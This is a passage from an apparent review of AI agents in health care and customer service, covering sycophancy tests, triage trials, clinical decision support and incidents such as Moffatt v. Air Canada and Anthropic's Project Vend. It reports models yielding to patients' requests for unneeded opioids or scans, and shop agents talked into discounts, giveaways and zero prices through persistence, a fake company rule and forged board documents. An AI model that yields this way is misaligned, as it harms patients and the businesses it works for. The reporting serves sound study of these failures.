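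Pressure can also lead to overtreatment. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a simulated patient ask a doctor model for opioids for back pain, antibiotics for a viral sinus infection, or a CT scan for a migraine-type headache, none of which the guidelines recommended. The patient repeated the request over ten exchanges. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the doctor model had given in, and they agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on a sample of 95 conversations.

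Across 19 models, the AI doctor agreed to 44% of requests for scans, 38% for antibiotics and 27% for opioids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini refused every request, while Mistral Medium 3.1 agreed to all of them. GPT-5 refused every request for opioids and antibiotics but agreed to 52% of those for scans, so a clinic that tested only drug requests would have missed this. Peng and colleagues found that it made little difference whether the patient expressed fear, cited a study or simply persisted, and that the choice of model mattered far more.

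In the recorded consultations, by contrast, GPT-5 gave in to none of the 261 patients who resisted care, but those patients were not trying to wear the doctor down, and the test scored only one reply. Real patients' behavior probably falls between the two designs. Few would argue for ten rounds, but many would mention once or twice that a friend had the same thing and was fine.

### Scripted and real patients

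Gourabathina and colleagues use typing errors and extra spaces to represent patients with limited English or little experience of technology, but no such patients wrote the messages. A real patient with limited English may also choose the wrong word for a pain, leave out a symptom or misunderstand a question. The rewritten messages exclude these difficulties by design, so the study measures only the effect of the errors and spaces, which could be much smaller than the total disadvantage such patients face.

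Simulated patients have the opposite limitation of knowing too much. In the test by Luo and colleagues, each patient has a list of 8 to 16 relevant facts in plain language, and even the patient who withholds facts can supply them when a model asks well. A real woman with chest pain may not have noticed that she is sweating, or may not connect her aching arm to the pain. In the recorded consultations, human doctors had already asked most of the questions before the model took over, so that test provides little evidence about whether a model would have asked them itself.

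None of these experiments shows what patients do with the advice, which only trials with real participants can measure.

### Agents that act on medical records

Nearly all this evidence concerns advice. When a model in the test by Peng and colleagues agrees to order a scan, no order reaches a hospital. A service agent could book the scan, or give the woman with chest pain a routine appointment next week. That appointment might reassure her more than advice would, because it would look as if the clinic had assessed her.

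Few tests cover such agents, though τ-Trait includes a small set of telehealth tasks. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a clinical agent that calls tools while talking to a simulated patient, who volunteers her main complaint but reveals her history and medicines only when asked directly. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) builds its simulated patients from real health records. In its tests, models scored at least 4.4 out of 5 for interviewing, but they repeated questions and failed to ask about past illnesses.

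Access to records could also make an agent safer than it appears in these tests. A medication list would have shown the haloperidol that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never asked about, and a chart might have listed haemophilia. Luo and colleagues, whose experiment gave the models no records, recommend checking patients' statements against such sources, particularly when questions alone can't expose a false account.

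## Trials in which people consult AI about their health

Real patients have to work out for themselves which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much this matters in a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in Britain. They registered the design and analysis plan in advance, and later added tests of the models alone to help explain the results.

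### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. In one, a student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on which of five levels of care was right: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Every scenario also included details of the patient's life and medical history that had little to do with the problem, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

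Participants imagined that they were the patient. They chose a level of care and named all the conditions that had influenced their choice. The named conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. Each of three groups could chat for as long as they liked with one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group produced 600 responses between August and October 2024.

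### Results with and without a model

The models did well when the researchers gave them the full text of a scenario and asked them the same two questions, but less well in conversation with participants.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
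| Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

The participants' own answers were worse still. In each of the three groups with a model, at most 34.5% of responses named a relevant condition and at most 44.2% chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the responses from people with a model named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group's would. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors recommended.

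The figures for naming conditions overstate the gap between models and people. The scoring didn't penalize wrong guesses, so a model that listed many possibilities had an advantage over participants, who listed 1.33 conditions on average. The question about the level of care doesn't have this problem, and it matters more for safety. On that question, a more accurate model did not lead people to better decisions. GPT-4o alone beat Llama 3 alone by 16 points, but the people who used either model scored within about two points of the control group.

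Participants who had used GPT-4o did no better than the control group, but they may not have noticed, since they were more willing than the control group to recommend AI to friends and family for medical questions.

### How the conversations failed

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the information needed. Only seven of these participants mentioned further symptoms later, some because the model asked. One participant with the symptoms of gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, Bean told Riddle (2026) that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model."

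Leaving out one fact could change the advice. Two participants, given a scenario about bleeding around the brain, told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. Sudden onset is one of the main warning signs of such a bleed, so the difference between the messages was medically important, though Bean and colleagues present the case as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. GPT-4o could have asked the second participant how the headache began, and the other symptoms were alarming enough to justify urgent care even without that detail.

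The models also misread what people wrote. In two transcripts, a model wrote mainly about one term that was not central to the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. One model gave a British participant part of an American phone number and recommended calling the Australian emergency line. Participants could sometimes correct such mistakes. When Llama 3 misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

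Participants often failed to use even a correct suggestion. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, at least twice the rate at which participants named one in their final answers. Models usually offered more than one possibility (2.21 on average), and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions participants named at the end, 38.7% were on the list, so participants were hardly better at picking out the right suggestions than if they had chosen at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

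Thirty transcripts are too few to show how common each kind of failure is. The participants were also acting, as in the customer-service studies, and real pain or fear could change how people describe their symptoms and read the advice.

### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Developers often test medical models with questions from licensing exams. Bean and colleagues selected 236 such questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people. But these scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model on the same scenario. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of participants using it answered the scenario correctly.

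Simulated patients did not predict people's results much better. The researchers gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to play a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models ten times. These simulated patients chose the right level of care in 57.3% of conversations and named a relevant condition in 60.7%, well above the results for people. They also varied less than people did. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

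In scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people scored only two or three points higher on the level of care. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but they give developers little reason to rely on simulated patients of this kind. The instructions didn't tell the simulated patients to leave out symptoms, so the test largely missed this problem, which appeared in half of the transcripts. Scripts that make simulated patients withhold facts are more realistic, though someone still has to guess which facts real people would omit.

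### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

The finding that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies comes from cases of asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Ramaswamy and colleagues separately tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. ChatGPT Health also often recommended too much care, advising a doctor's visit in 83 of 128 responses about complaints that people could safely watch at home, although it sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

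The explanations for the asthma advice suggest that missing information was only part of the problem. In one version of the case, the patient's message reported a slightly raised level of carbon dioxide in his blood. ChatGPT Health identified this as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but played it down, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

Another test examined the banner that directs people at risk of suicide to a crisis line. A 27-year-old patient wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses to this message, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which did not make him any safer. Of the 14 versions of seven such cases, only four triggered the banner.

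OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". Fraile Navarro and colleagues made the same objection in more detail. The test prompt told the system to rely only on the message and to choose a level of care even if it would normally ask questions first. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues let six other models answer freely, about 60% of the answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report, and 37% asked a direct question. Their reviewing physician also disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department, although the three physicians who set the original answers had agreed closely with one another.

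Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original prompts word for word on the six models. The models under-triaged the emergencies in 8 of 48 responses, all about the asthma case without test results. This result does not refute the original study's 52%, because Fraile Navarro's team could not access ChatGPT Health in Australia and used only the basic version of each case. ChatGPT Health itself made one error in four on those basic versions. The 52% also covers versions in which the original researchers changed the patient's race, sex or access to care, or added what friends had said.

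Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was lenient because real patients give less complete information than their written cases did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients can also answer questions. The British trial allowed conversations of any length, yet people still often failed to supply the information the model needed. The chance to ask questions is therefore not enough unless the model uses it well. An earlier version of the paper by Fraile Navarro and colleagues claimed that natural conversation "rescues" triage, but they withdrew this claim after their second experiment. They now say the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

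### Whether newer models would help people more

According to Riddle, OpenAI also replied that Bean and colleagues had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and ChatGPT Health ran on a small version of GPT-5 when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it.

Newer consumer models make fairly few triage errors when researchers write the patient's message. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged the patient in 4.7% of its 150 responses about respiratory problems, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. Even the best of them recognized all the warning signs in only 88% of high-risk cases. These results can't show whether members of the public would now do better, because researchers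 had already decided what to mention, which many participants in Britain failed to do. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit.

### Clinicians with an AI safety net in Kenya

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, clinicians describe the patient to the AI. Most are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Whenever an officer finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or medicines, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes to GPT-4o. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one means optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing but may reject the advice. The tool changes nothing itself, so the officer decides whether to change the treatment.

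*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinical officers with and without a tool called AI Consult. Physicians who did not know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% and 57%.

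Some of this improvement may come from better notes, because the physicians rated the notes and never saw the patients. Two physicians rating the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

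The alerts had little effect until Penda coached its staff. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a serious concern unresolved, counting alerts that the software recorded but did not show to the comparison group. Penda then improved the software, appointed advocates in each clinic and showed officers how they compared with colleagues. The share fell to 20% for officers with the tool and stayed at 40% for the rest. Some alerts about prescriptions also came too late, because some officers were used to writing up treatment after the patient had left for the pharmacy.

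*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of whether patients recovered better when clinical officers used AI Consult. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

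The odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, but the result was not statistically significant. The adjustment changed the result because the groups' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better in the AI group. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but they estimate that measuring its effect on rare events such as deaths would require more than 100,000 patients.

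### Who caught the errors

Officers using the Kenyan tool could be alerted to their own mistakes and could also catch the tool's. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts and the officers' responses to them. The experts considered the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate in 918 cases and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 42. In those 42 cases, the officer had a chance to reject the advice before it affected the patient.

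Officers were less reliable at accepting good advice. They followed the alert fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts judged 71.6% of these decisions unjustified, so even trained clinicians, like the participants in Britain, often failed to use correct advice properly. Some patients benefited when officers did respond. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reports that an officer named Njeri referred a child to a specialist, who confirmed a diagnosis she says she would have missed without the tool.

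### Patients interviewed before a clinic visit

Google Research tested AMIE, its system for interviewing patients, at a primary care clinic at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients with a new complaint described it to AMIE before seeing a clinician, while a human supervisor watched and could step in. According to ReachMD, the diagnosis finally entered in the patient's chart was on AMIE's list of possible diagnoses in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Blinded raters found AMIE's plans about as safe as those of the clinic's doctors, but less practical and less cost-effective.

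The 90% describes the AI's suggestions, while the 34.5% in the British trial describes the patients' conclusions, so the two are not comparable. A closer comparison is with the 66–73% of British conversations in which the model mentioned a relevant condition. AMIE's figure may be higher because it interviewed patients better, because the patients were describing their own symptoms, or because it listed more possibilities. A doctor who had read AMIE's summary might also have been more likely to settle on one of its suggestions. Supervisors warned of this risk in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

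Supervision also helped patients with practical problems they would face alone at home. Some needed live help to log in and share their screen, and older patients often took a long time because they typed slowly and had many medicines to list. The study left out some patients who might have had more trouble. According to a copy of the registration published by Syfrah, it excluded people whose records do not list English as a primary language, as well as visits about pregnancy or mental health.

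### Why supervised results do not carry over to people at home

The British trial tested GPT-4o among other models, and AI Consult used a later version of it. GPT-4o did not help members of the public choose the right care, but it helped clinicians write better treatment plans. The tasks and measures differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast shows that results depend heavily on the people and procedures around a model.

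| | Person at home with a chatbot | Patient using AMIE before a visit | Clinical officer using AI Consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the facts | The person, who may not know which symptoms matter | The patient, in an interview led by the AI | The officer, who has questioned and examined the patient |
| Who checks the advice | Nobody else | A supervisor during the interview, then a doctor | The officer, before treating the patient |
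| When a mistake is likely to show | When symptoms get worse | During the interview or at the visit | During the consultation, or at follow-up |

The delay is most dangerous in the first setting, where a person who wrongly stays at home with a bleed around the brain may learn of the mistake only after the best time for treatment has passed. In Kenya, an officer could reject a bad suggestion within seconds, but a mistake that both the officer and the tool missed could go unnoticed for days.

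A service agent that arranges care for patients could fit any of these columns. If it books a routine appointment from the patient's own description and nobody reviews the booking, it has the same weaknesses as the chatbot that patients use at home, even if it runs on the same model as a successful tool for clinicians. If a nurse reads the conversation the same morning, the nurse could notice that the agent never asked how suddenly the patient's headache began.

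## Incidents and records from deployed services

Incidents in live services involve real customers and real financial losses. A single incident shows that a failure can happen and what it costs, but estimating how often it happens also requires counting the conversations that went well. An incident is evidence about difficult customers only if the agent would have served a cooperative customer correctly.

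### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue.

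This was wrong. The reply linked to a page on bereavement travel, where the airline ruled out requests made after the trip. Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule against later claims. Moffatt bought two full-fare tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the reduction on 17 November, the day before the flight home. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

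Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the page the chatbot linked to gave the correct rule, but Rivers replied that customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms, but this defence failed because the airline never submitted them. A company that submitted its terms might have more success with this defence.

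Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave misleading information, and that Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on that information. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The fares itemized in the decision differ by C$670.88, so two addition errors made the damages C$20 too low.

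The case shows the harm a wrong answer can do, but it doesn't show that difficult input led to the wrong answer. Moffatt asked clearly, kept a screenshot and followed the instructions, much like the cooperative users in standard tests. The case is also weak evidence about current service agents. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary, notes that it is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all. The conversation predates ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot's mistake was giving the customer wrong information, not making a wrong change to a record.

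### A car dealer's mistaken offer

In a more recent Canadian case, a chatbot negotiated with a customer over the price of his car. *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026) retells a CBC News report about Zach Giacomelli, who wanted to sell his car back to BMW Toronto because it needed a major repair. The chatbot, "Quinn", texted him questions about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. He asked for slightly more, and Quinn arranged a meeting for that afternoon to "lock it in". A salesperson then phoned to explain that Quinn was a chatbot, the offer was a mistake, and the dealership would pay at most C$20,000. The dealership reinstated the original offer after CBC contacted it.

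Nothing in the report suggests that Giacomelli was vague or difficult. The sales manager said that a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the price the dealership would pay. The OECD incident database entry, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), instead attributes the harm directly to a chatbot malfunction, in a passage labelled as AI-generated. Researchers counting incidents by cause could therefore get different totals from the database than from the manager's account.

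### Customers who kept asking for a discount

A customer's persistence seems to have caused a chatbot to fail in a British case from February 2026. The news site dev.ua reported that the owner of an online business said on Reddit that a customer had persuaded the website's chatbot to give a 25% discount, then bargained it up to 80%, on an order of more than £8,000. When the owner tried to cancel the order, the customer threatened to sue. The account comes from an anonymous post by someone who wanted to get out of the sale, so it is weak evidence that the conversation went as described.

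Anthropic has published much fuller accounts of a similar weakness. In *Project Vend*, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, and it let many others use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned the 25% discount for Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of the customers, the agent agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

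The agent also lost money for reasons other than pressure from customers. It priced metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without researching them, and it did not take up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented, so even a customer who did not try to bargain could have sent money to the wrong place.

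Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did better, with newer models, better tools and a second agent acting as chief executive. After the executive's arrival, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the full price of the item each time, so tracking only discounts would have made the problem look nearly solved. The executive refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many.

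The fall in discounts may also make the agents look better than they were, because Anthropic noticed its employees growing tired of asking for deals. The company suspects that many of the remaining problems arose because the models were trained to be helpful and so made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people judge its models, though it published many embarrassing details.

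These customers were not typical. Anthropic says its employees immediately tried to get the agent to misbehave, and journalists who tested it went further. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, Joanna Stern describes three weeks with the shop in the newspaper's newsroom. The agent followed its rules while only a handful of colleagues were in the chat, but it became easier to manipulate after nearly 70 journalists joined. One reporter exchanged more than 140 messages with it before it declared everything free for a day. A colleague then cited an obviously fake company rule, and the agent cut all its prices to zero. By around then, it had lost more than $1,000. The version with a chief executive resisted until the first reporter forged board meeting documents.

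The newsroom experiment mixed forged documents, which are an attack, with repeated requests for a lower price, which ordinary customers also make, so its losses can't be used to estimate those of a normal shop. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs suggested that the agent lost track of its instructions as the conversation history grew. If so, the same problem could arise in ordinary service, where an anxious customer who keeps asking for clarification could also lengthen a conversation.

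### An AI receptionist at doctors' surgeries

Callers have had trouble with Emma, an AI phone receptionist that some general practice (GP) surgeries in South Yorkshire use. It asks why the patient is calling, takes personal details and sends a written request to the surgery, but does not diagnose. A member of staff reads the request and decides what happens next.

*Talking to a computer when you ring your GP* (2026) collects accounts from patients, receptionists and practice managers. Healthwatch Doncaster, which gathers patients' views of local health services, spent six months on it. The most common complaint was that the phone system, Emma, did not understand Yorkshire accents. One patient could not make her answers understood in any of four calls, and at one surgery the system could not handle a patient's postcode. When the system fails to recognize a word, it asks the caller to spell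 it, sometimes in the "alpha, bravo, charlie" alphabet. Spelling can prevent a dangerous mistake with the name of a medicine, but few patients know that alphabet or can spell their medication.

Older patients said they had trouble following the questions, and several were afraid that a wrong answer would end the call. Another patient was in serious pain and needed to see someone that day. The system repeated itself and could not understand her. After she explained her symptoms, it told her to go to the emergency department, and she hung up in tears.

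According to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*, a surgery's AI receptionist, Emma, could not understand a woman whose stroke had left her speech fragmented. It also asked her not to use the speakerphone, which she needed because she could hold the handset with only one hand. She moved to another practice, and the surgery later withdrew the system.

In these cases, unlike in Moffatt's, the caller's speech very probably contributed to the failure. The complaints fit the results of simulated calls, in which accents and misheard details caused many failures. But Healthwatch Doncaster does not report how many people it heard from or what share of callers had trouble. Before it began, it had also told the first surgery that Emma was not a good idea, and it now promotes its own guide for surgeries. It acknowledges that people mostly get in touch when something has gone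 wrong, and it reports that many patients, especially younger ones, prefer the system to queueing on the phone.

Emma also affected people who had never spoken to it. At one surgery, patients who could not use it began arriving before the doors opened at eight and took the same-day appointments, leaving none for people still answering its questions on the phone. Patients became more aggressive towards the receptionists, so the surgery stopped same-day bookings in person. That removed the only route that had worked for people who couldn't manage the phone. The surgery has since switched Emma off, and a surgery in Sheffield has dropped its own system.

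A surgery in Barnsley has kept its system longer than any other surgery in the report. Staff morale collapsed at first, but after six months the manager said she would do it again. Healthwatch Doncaster found that the systems worked well where a member of staff read the output, reported errors and checked the corrections. It considers this work realistically a full-time job.

A fair comparison also has to include what callers would face without Emma. Some patients whom the agent mishears may otherwise get no answer at all. At the first surgery Healthwatch Doncaster dealt with, the most common complaint in patient surveys had been that people could not get through on the phone. The journalist Rory Cellan-Jones visited a practice that had lost five of the six receptionists it had recruited since the previous July.

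### Company figures and hazard lists

Suppliers publish more favourable figures. *AI-powered reception* (2025), a conference advertisement for Emma, advertises savings of up to 80% on the cost of handling calls. But one practice manager told Healthwatch Doncaster that the system cost as much as a full-time employee, and another surgery told its patients in writing that it cost more than a receptionist. Neither had cut a reception post. The 80% figure is the best case, and a surgery that keeps all its receptionists would save nothing on their wages.

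Call statistics can mislead as well. The call from the woman who hung up in tears counts as answered in the figures that surgeries receive. NHS North East London (2026) suggests that practices seek assurances about service standards, such as 99.9% availability during surgery hours. That target protects patients from outages, but an agent could meet it and still misunderstand half of its calls.

Some services fail without an incident because people don't use them. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that technology leaders at American health systems are dropping AI tools that patients ignored or that the health systems' records software had made redundant. One of the dropped tools was a virtual navigator at Baptist Health.

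The most prominent ranking of such risks, ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, put chatbots first for 2026. ECRI, an American non-profit organization that investigates patient safety, draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and its own tests. In one test, a chatbot wrongly approved placing an electrode over a patient's shoulder blade during surgery, which could have caused burns. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and excluded those designed for health. The list therefore provides little evidence about agents that book appointments, and its order reflects ECRI's judgment of the danger rather than a count of injured patients.

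In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate AI errors in patient care. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes the lack of such reports as a critical gap.

### Who bears the loss

A customer usually bears the loss first, and has to persuade the company to take it over.

| Case | Loss | Who bore it |
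|---|---|---|
| Air Canada | C$650.88 in excess fares, by the tribunal's calculation | Moffatt for 15 months, then the airline |
| BMW Toronto | About C$7,000 above the price the dealership intended | The dealership, after a call from CBC |
| British online business | Most of the price of an order | Unsettled when the owner asked for advice |
| Emma | Repeated calls, lost appointments, a change of surgery | Patients |

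*Moffatt* is the decision usually cited for holding a company liable for its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), a July review of chatbot liability, still begins with it. The decision has limited legal force because, as Business Law Today acknowledges, it did not come from a court. Tribunals and courts elsewhere can decide otherwise, but the reasoning that a company is responsible for its own website does not depend on anything specific to Canada.

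The principle is harder to apply when the customer has not yet acted on the mistake. Moffatt had already paid for two flights, but Giacomelli still had his car, so his claim would have depended on whether a contract existed. *Is an AI Chatbot an OMVIC Salesperson?*, published by UCDA, a trade association for Ontario car dealers, argues that there was no contract, because Giacomelli had made a counteroffer, which legally rejects the original offer, and because Ontario requires a signed contract and a registered human salesperson. But a lawyer consulted by CBC thought it was reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to settle it. No court had to decide, because the dealership paid. The association says the dealership did so to undo the bad publicity.

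*The Bot Gave Away the Store*, a law-journal article prompted by the British discount, argues that courts should hold businesses to their chatbots' statements under existing law instead of waiting for special statutes. It relies on apparent authority, the doctrine that a business is bound by an agent's deal if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe that the agent could make it. This would protect a customer who accepts an ordinary refund or a modest discount, but someone who had bargained a chatbot up from a 25% discount to 80% would find it harder to show that he believed the business had authorized the price.

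### Disclosure, human staff and medical devices

Giacomelli did not know that he was negotiating with software. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires that people be told when they are talking with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and set August 2026 as the start date. Disclosure alone does not give customers a way to reach a person. EU data-protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but that is much narrower than a right to speak to an employee about a lost parcel.

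Since 2016, the NHS Accessible Information Standard has required GP surgeries in England to identify and meet patients' communication needs. Healthwatch Doncaster says surgeries must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled patients and involve patients before deciding on changes such as adopting an AI receptionist. But each surgery is an independent business, and the local NHS board can't order it to adopt or abandon one.

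Whether a caller can reach a person depends largely on how each surgery has set up its system. Suppliers told Healthwatch Doncaster that a caller who mentions having no smartphone or internet would not automatically reach a receptionist, although the surgery could arrange this. Every surgery can also keep a list of phone numbers that bypass the agent. Hardly any patients know about the list, and some surgeries accept requests to join it only by email or online form, which excludes many of the people who need it.

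Medical-device rules depend on what a system is for. ECRI notes that general chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, even though people use them for health advice. Emma's maker, QuantumLoop Technologies, says in its entry in a government supplier directory (Digital Marketplace, *QUANTUMLOOP TECHNOLOGIES LTD*) that the product is registered in Class 1, the lowest risk class, and that automated triage is "coming soon". At present a person reads each request. An agent that sorted patients by urgency could under-triage them, treating their cases as less urgent than they are, and health experiments have measured this error in models.

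The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still consulting on generative AI medical devices in late 2026. A telehealth trade group responded to the agency's discussion paper, which creates no obligations, by calling for manufacturers to be accountable and for joint federal and state trials of new rules (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). In November, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform after hospitals start using them (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). ECRI's president urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who has the power to take a device offline.

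### Failures that leave no record

Moffatt's case exists because the customer saved a screenshot, exchanged emails with the airline for months and pursued a C$880 claim without a lawyer. Other customers may have received the same answer and given up, or never learned that a lower fare existed. People can't report mistakes they don't notice, such as the incorrect bag charges that agents make in tests. Patients who switch to another practice because they can't get past the AI receptionist don't appear in its complaint figures either.

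The number of conversations is usually unknown too, so complaint rates can't be calculated. Twenty complaints from 200 calls would be a far higher rate than twenty from two million, but even a low rate wouldn't be reassuring, because most dissatisfied callers don't complain. QuantumLoop advertises millions of calls but doesn't report how many ended with the patient getting what they needed.

Publicity distorts the record further. Newspapers are more likely to report on an agent that buys a PlayStation and gives it away than on one that mishears a postcode. Companies also have a stronger reason to look for errors that cost them money than for errors that cost their customers money. Published incidents may therefore overstate how common overgenerous agents are relative to agents that refuse valid refunds or fail to understand callers. Healthwatch Doncaster found that almost no surgeries count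 the callers who give up, and its guide includes a request that they do so.

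## Tests of remedies

Most tested remedies train the agent differently, improve the information it has before it acts, or check its actions before they change the records. Researchers have usually measured the gains on standard tasks with cooperative simulated customers, so it is often unclear how well each remedy works for difficult customers.

### Training on difficult customers

Companies often save money by training a small model on conversations from their own service. Shim and colleagues trained three small models on successful booking conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and a cooperative simulated customer. The models' success rates with cooperative customers rose from mostly below 4% to above 90%, but rose less with difficult customers.

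They then trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-3B, on conversations with difficult customers as well. The table shows its success rates in per cent.

| Training conversations | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative customers only | 91.6 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 85.1 | 73.0 | 78.8 |
| Equal shares of the four difficult behaviours | 93.5 | 85.7 | 87.4 | 89.6 | 78.4 | 86.9 |
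| Extra conversations with incomplete messages | 91.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 87.6 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

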